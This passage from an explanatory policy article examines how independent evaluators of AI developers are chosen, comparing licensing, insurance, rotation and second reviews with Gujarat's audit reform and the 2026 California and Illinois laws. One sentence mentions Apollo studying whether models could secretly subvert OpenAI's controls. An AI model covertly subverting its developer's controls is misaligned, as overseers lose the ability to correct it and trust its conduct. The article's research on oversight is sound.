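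Licensing is a weak remedy by itself. Gujarat's auditors had certificates, and the American credit rating agencies that gave top marks to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis had government approval. Banks could go from one approved agency to another until they got the rating they wanted. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore keep checking evaluators after they get a licence, by inspecting randomly selected assessments and, where feasible, slipping test cases into their ordinary work. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, since advice can earn them more than the assessment.

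An insurer has a better reason to be accurate, because it loses money when it underestimates a risk. But its losses stop at the limit of the policy. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the cost. It would therefore have good reason to study common accidents but much less reason to study catastrophes, which are the main concern of many expert panels. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could shop around for a lenient one.

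Rotation would interrupt the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues described in accounting, because a new evaluator has no past approvals to defend. But a new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and will learn about them mostly from the developer's staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. Rotation also does little if the client picks every replacement, as Gujarat's three-year limit shows.

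A second evaluator helps most when it examines the same evidence separately and someone other than the developer appoints it. OpenAI's four evaluators don't provide this check if each covers a different subject. For example, Apollo is studying whether models could secretly subvert OpenAI's controls, while Goodfire is focusing on monitoring training runs. If one is too lenient, the others may never look at the evidence that would show it.

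The most promising approach for AI is probably close to the Gujarat package: a compulsory fund, evaluators randomly assigned from a public list for terms of several years, and a second evaluator that rechecks a sample of claims. Nobody has tested it on AI developers. It would need a law, because a developer can refuse to admit an evaluator it didn't choose.

### What the new state laws require

California and Illinois passed relevant laws in 2026, but as researchers describe the requirements, both states still let developers choose their evaluators.

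California's SB 813 lets organisations apply to a state agency for official status as independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues report that applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations need this status by 2028 to act in that role, but the law doesn't require any developer to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Knowing who the auditors are would help the state investigate complaints, but registration doesn't make an auditor independent.

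Illinois went further with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028. Charnock and colleagues quote the central duty to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer hires the auditor, so it is still the auditor's client, as factories were under Gujarat's old system. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, one of which is to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer could pass the audit with a weak framework that it followed faithfully.

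California sets a standard for evaluators' independence but doesn't require anyone to use evaluators who meet it, while Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer hire the auditor. The two approaches would be stronger together, but developers could still choose the most lenient evaluator on the approved list unless the state assigned evaluators itself.
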